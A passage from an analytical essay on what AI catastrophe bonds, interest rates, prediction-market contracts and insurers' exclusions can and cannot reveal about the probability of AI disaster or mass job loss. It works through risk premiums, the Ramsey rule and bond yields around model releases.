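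AI Frontiers hopes AI catastrophe bonds will do something similar. Reinsurers could use the bonds' prices to set their own, and investors could compare the interest that different developers pay. But part of that interest would be a surcharge based on a safety index, so a difference in what two developers pay might only reflect their scores on the index.

AI Frontiers also argues that if investors refused the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors also avoid securities that are unfamiliar or hard to resell. The auction of the housing trusts that Shiller's company designed stalled partly because people feared something new, a reason unrelated to house prices. A failed AI bond sale would be stronger evidence of high AI risk if the same investors had bought a cyber bond on similar terms that week.

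### Why a price is not a probability

AI Frontiers expects an AI bond with a 2% expected loss to pay 10% to 14% a year, so treating the interest rate as the expected loss would overstate the risk five to seven times. Dividing the interest rate by a typical multiple (the ratio of interest to expected loss) is also unreliable, because multiples vary. A 12% payment is consistent with a 3% expected loss at a multiple of 4, or a 1.5% expected loss at a multiple of 8. Beazley's cyber bonds became about a third cheaper to issue for the same modelled risk in two years as investors got used to them. Someone who watched only the interest would have concluded that a huge cyberattack was becoming less likely.

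The gap between the interest and the expected loss is the risk premium, the extra return that investors want for bearing a risk. Some of it compensates them for tying up money and for doubts about the model. With AI, much of it would reflect the timing of losses, because a disaster would probably hit investors' shares as well as their bonds. For the same reason, people will pay more than the expected payout for a contract that pays them in bad times.

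Hanson's certificate shows how large the effect can be. Write q for the probability of mass job loss and v for the value of a dollar after it, relative to a dollar if it never happens. If the fund is worth the same either way, then

price of the certificate ÷ price of the share = qv / (qv + 1 − q)

In the example from Chen of a sudden jump in AI's abilities, a dollar becomes worth about 3.2 times as much to a household whose spending has fallen by a quarter. A 2% chance of mass job loss would then make the certificate cost $6.13 instead of $2. The same formula shows what a $3 price could mean:

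| Whose needs set the price | Value of a dollar after the event (v) | Probability that a $3 price implies |
|---|---|---|
| Households that would lose a quarter of their spending | 3.2 | 1.0% |
| People whose spending would not change | 1 | 3.0% |
| Owners of AI shares who would be much richer | 0.5 | 5.8% |

Nobody can tell from the price which group sets it. If machines made the fund's companies more profitable, so that the fund was worth more after the event, the certificate would cost even more.

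This creates a conflict between Hanson's two aims, insurance and forecasting. The more workers buy certificates for protection, the further they push the price above the probability, which makes the price a worse forecast. Changes in the price are a better guide than its level, although fear can raise the premium even when nobody has learned anything new.

### Outcomes that no contract can price

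A contract that pays $1 million if AI kills everyone is worth nothing, however likely that is, because nobody would be left to collect. A contract that pays if humanity survives is worth as much as an ordinary bond, because the buyer would be dead in the only case where it doesn't pay. A payout would also be useless if AI created extreme abundance.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) shows that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the scenarios in which money still matters. Hanson's price is such a ratio. If investors saw a 30% chance of extinction and, provided people survived, a 3% chance of mass job loss, the $100 share would fall in value, but its certificate would still cost 3% of the share's price.

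An online proposal for "apocalypse insurance" tries to avoid the problem by having AI developers pay everyone in advance for putting their lives at risk, much as an airline might owe a tiny sum to people who live under its flight paths. The riskier a company's work, the more it would owe, until reckless projects became unaffordable.

One reply estimates what the AI industry would owe for the risk it creates. It uses forecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and values the world at 20 years of its output, excluding the value of human lives. Spread over 77 years, the industry would owe about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 for each person alive. By the same method, anyone whose work had a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year.

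Other replies doubt that any such payment could be fair. People value their lives differently. One commenter would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but would refuse any sum if already rich. If everyone had to agree, one refusal could stop the project. A developer might also offer people a slightly larger share of the wealth from a future superintelligence instead of paying them now. People would have less time to enjoy the money if disaster were expected sooner.

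Under the proposal, large prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could supply the probability. But a direct bet on extinction would fail for the reason above. The proposal is better as an argument about who should pay for a risk than as a way to measure it. Its writer doubts that society could organise the payments, and would rather have governments halt the work.

A bet on extinction can work if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic gives a worried person $1,000 now, and the worried person repays it with interest in ten years if the world still exists. At 5% a year, the repayment is $1,629. A borrower who sees a 50% chance of extinction by then expects to repay about $814 on average, so the loan looks cheap. This bet is an ordinary loan, and if enough people thought this way, their borrowing would raise interest rates.

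### What interest rates reveal about transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of transformative AI would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps by raising growth tenfold to about 30% a year. People who expect to become rich soon, or to die, have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth might raise them while a risk of extinction lowers them.

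A common formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this with an extra term for extinction:

r = ρ + γg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their spending, γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value to them, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, γ equal to 1, growth of 2% and no chance of extinction, r is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth instead, r would be 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, r would be 8%.

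In the original January 2023 version, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper uses inflation-linked bonds and surveys from many countries to support the link between expected growth and real interest rates. Countries where people expected faster growth tended to have higher real rates over the medium term. Earlier research that used short-term rates or other measures of inflation had found a weak or negative link.

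In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He concluded that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty. Even growth of 5% a year, which would be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

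The word "confidently" matters because long-term bond rates barely respond to outcomes that investors consider unlikely. Suppose the 30-year real rate would normally be 2%, and investors assign probability p to extinction or abundance making money worthless within 30 years. The bond then has a useful payoff only with probability 1 − p, so the rate becomes 1.02 ÷ (1 − p)^(1/30) − 1.

| Chance that money is worthless within 30 years | 30-year real interest rate |
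|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

A rate of 2.75% would therefore imply a chance of about 20% if the normal rate is 2%, 31% if it is 1.5%, and zero if it is 2.75%. Nobody knows the normal rate that precisely. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI's effect on it, while one Fed governor argued that tariffs were pushing it strongly down. Interest rates are much better evidence against the claim that money will almost certainly become worthless within the next decade, because even a 50% chance of that would lift a ten-year real rate from 2% to 9.3%.

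Critics also question the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that people may have more reason to save if growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040, for example, might save for it now. Another objection is that people who fear extinction may not borrow and spend, because they may plan only for the futures they survive, the only ones in which their plans matter.

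Two models by the same economist, Maresca, predict opposite effects of AI on interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that the wealth households hold when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control. Under that assumption, expecting transformative AI raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. In Maresca's 2026 model, which Andrews and Farboodi describe, AI moves income towards people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer, so they save more and interest rates fall.

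### How bonds have reacted to AI news

Andrews and Farboodi tested the idea on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. The simple theory predicts that yields will rise if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth.

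To test whether chance could explain the result, they made the same comparison with 5,000 sets of random dates. Counting 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates produced changes as extreme about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, so the evidence is weaker over the longer period. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before two of the releases, but dropping any single date made little difference, although dropping certain groups of two or three dates removed the statistical significance.

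In the simplest model, the falls imply that each release cut investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or cut the yearly chance they give to extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to nearly 3 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations. One is that AI profits go to rich households, which save much of them. Another is that faster growth makes US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases.

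These findings weaken the argument of Chow and colleagues. If good news about AI lowers yields because AI's profits go to people who save, low interest rates do not show that investors expect little from AI.

Yields rose during 2026, as the theory would predict if investors were becoming convinced, but several other causes would have had the same effect, including increased bond sales by both AI companies and governments. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields from late February to September was in real rates. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that by August, real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade.

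Two falls in AI shares that autumn did not separate these causes, because long-term yields responded differently to each. On 15 October the ten-year yield dropped 0.09 points to 5.10%, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). In early November another fall in AI shares had almost no effect on long-term yields. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, concludes that government deficits are keeping them high. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes October's drop in yields to panicked investors buying safe bonds, and November's rise to fear that the Federal Reserve would raise rates. None of these explanations depends on investors expecting explosive growth.

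### Bets on layoffs and unemployment

Prediction markets cover jobs more directly. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens, so its price in cents looks like a percentage chance. The March figures below come from Kalshi's page, the June figures from Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*, and the November figure from EconoTimes' *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year* (2026).

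| Event | Date in 2026 | Price of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025 | March | 70 cents |
| US unemployment above 5% in 2026 | March | 51 cents |
| US unemployment above 6% in 2026 | March | 23 cents |
| US unemployment above 8% before 2030 | June | 60 cents |
| US unemployment above 9% before 2030 | June | 47 cents |
| US productivity growth above 2% a year, 2026 to 2031 | November | 60 cents |

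None of these contracts mentions AI, and a recession could trigger most of them. The prices of the 2026 unemployment contracts now look pessimistic, since the rate was 4.0% in November, but this doesn't show that they were wrong, because an event with a 23% chance usually doesn't happen. The productivity contract would pay the same for growth of 2.1% as for 20%, so its price can't show whether traders expect explosive growth.

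The prices of the long contracts can also stay wrong because traders may earn too little by correcting them. At 47 cents for the 9% contract, betting against it costs 53 cents. A trader who thought the true chance was only 40% would expect to get back 60 cents on average by the end of 2029, a return of about 3.6% a year. Two-year government bonds paid nearly 4.8% in October, so unless the exchange paid interest on the money, that trader would have no reason to correct the price.

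Hedging can also raise these prices. In December 2025, Interactive Brokers' *A Cheaper Way to Hedge Recession, Job Losses* (2025) reported a 41% price on the broker's own exchange for a recession by the end of 2026. Kalshi's price was 16% by June 2026 and almost zero by 8 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). One result can't show whether 41% was too high. Economists can compare many recession forecasts with what happened, but they have no record of past waves of AI job loss to check prices against.

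Few people trade these contracts. The layoff market had attracted $937,174 by March. Gouker (2026) puts Kalshi's total trading in the third quarter at about $142 billion in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, with nearly half of it in bets that combine several outcomes. At that pace, the exchange handles the layoff market's total in under a minute. According to Struct's *How high will US unemployment go in 2026*, a similar market on peak unemployment in 2026 had 813 traders by May, who had traded less than $500 each on average.

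A few well-informed people can move the price in a market this small. Managers planning a mass layoff could bet on it before telling their staff. Their bets would make the price more accurate but discourage everyone else from trading. ABC News' *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (2026) reported in June that Kalshi would start asking some customers about their jobs.

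Manipulation would become a greater danger if governments acted on the prices. Suppose Congress extended unemployment benefits whenever the 9% contract rose above 50 cents. A campaign group that wanted the benefits could buy enough contracts to push the price that high, perhaps for less than lobbying would cost. Other traders could profit by betting against the group, and in a busy market they probably would. In a small market whose contracts run for years, the false price might last long enough to trigger the extension.

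Forecasting sites avoid the risk premium because their users don't bet money. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of human-level AI before 2040 has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023. Far fewer of the site's users forecast AI's effect on the economy. In June 2026, according to Andrews and Farboodi, its question about when world output will grow 30% in a year had 144 forecasters, compared with more than 1,900 for its main question on general AI.

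### What insurers' refusals signal

The lack of data and the size of the possible losses can lead insurers to exclude AI risks even if a disaster is unlikely, so these exclusions don't necessarily indicate high risk. Ordinary policies similarly exclude war even in peaceful countries. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss has an expected cost of $100 million a year, less than American motor insurers pay out in a day. An insurer might still refuse to cover it, because a single claim would bankrupt the company.

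The exclusions are evidence that insurers can't yet price AI losses with confidence. They are weaker evidence about everyday chatbot mistakes, because an exclusion for all generative AI removes small, predictable losses along with the disasters. The premiums and claims of insurers that sell AI cover would be better evidence, but most of those premiums are private. If the price of insuring the same chatbot rose 50%, it would mean that insurers had learned something about its mistakes or become more afraid of them.
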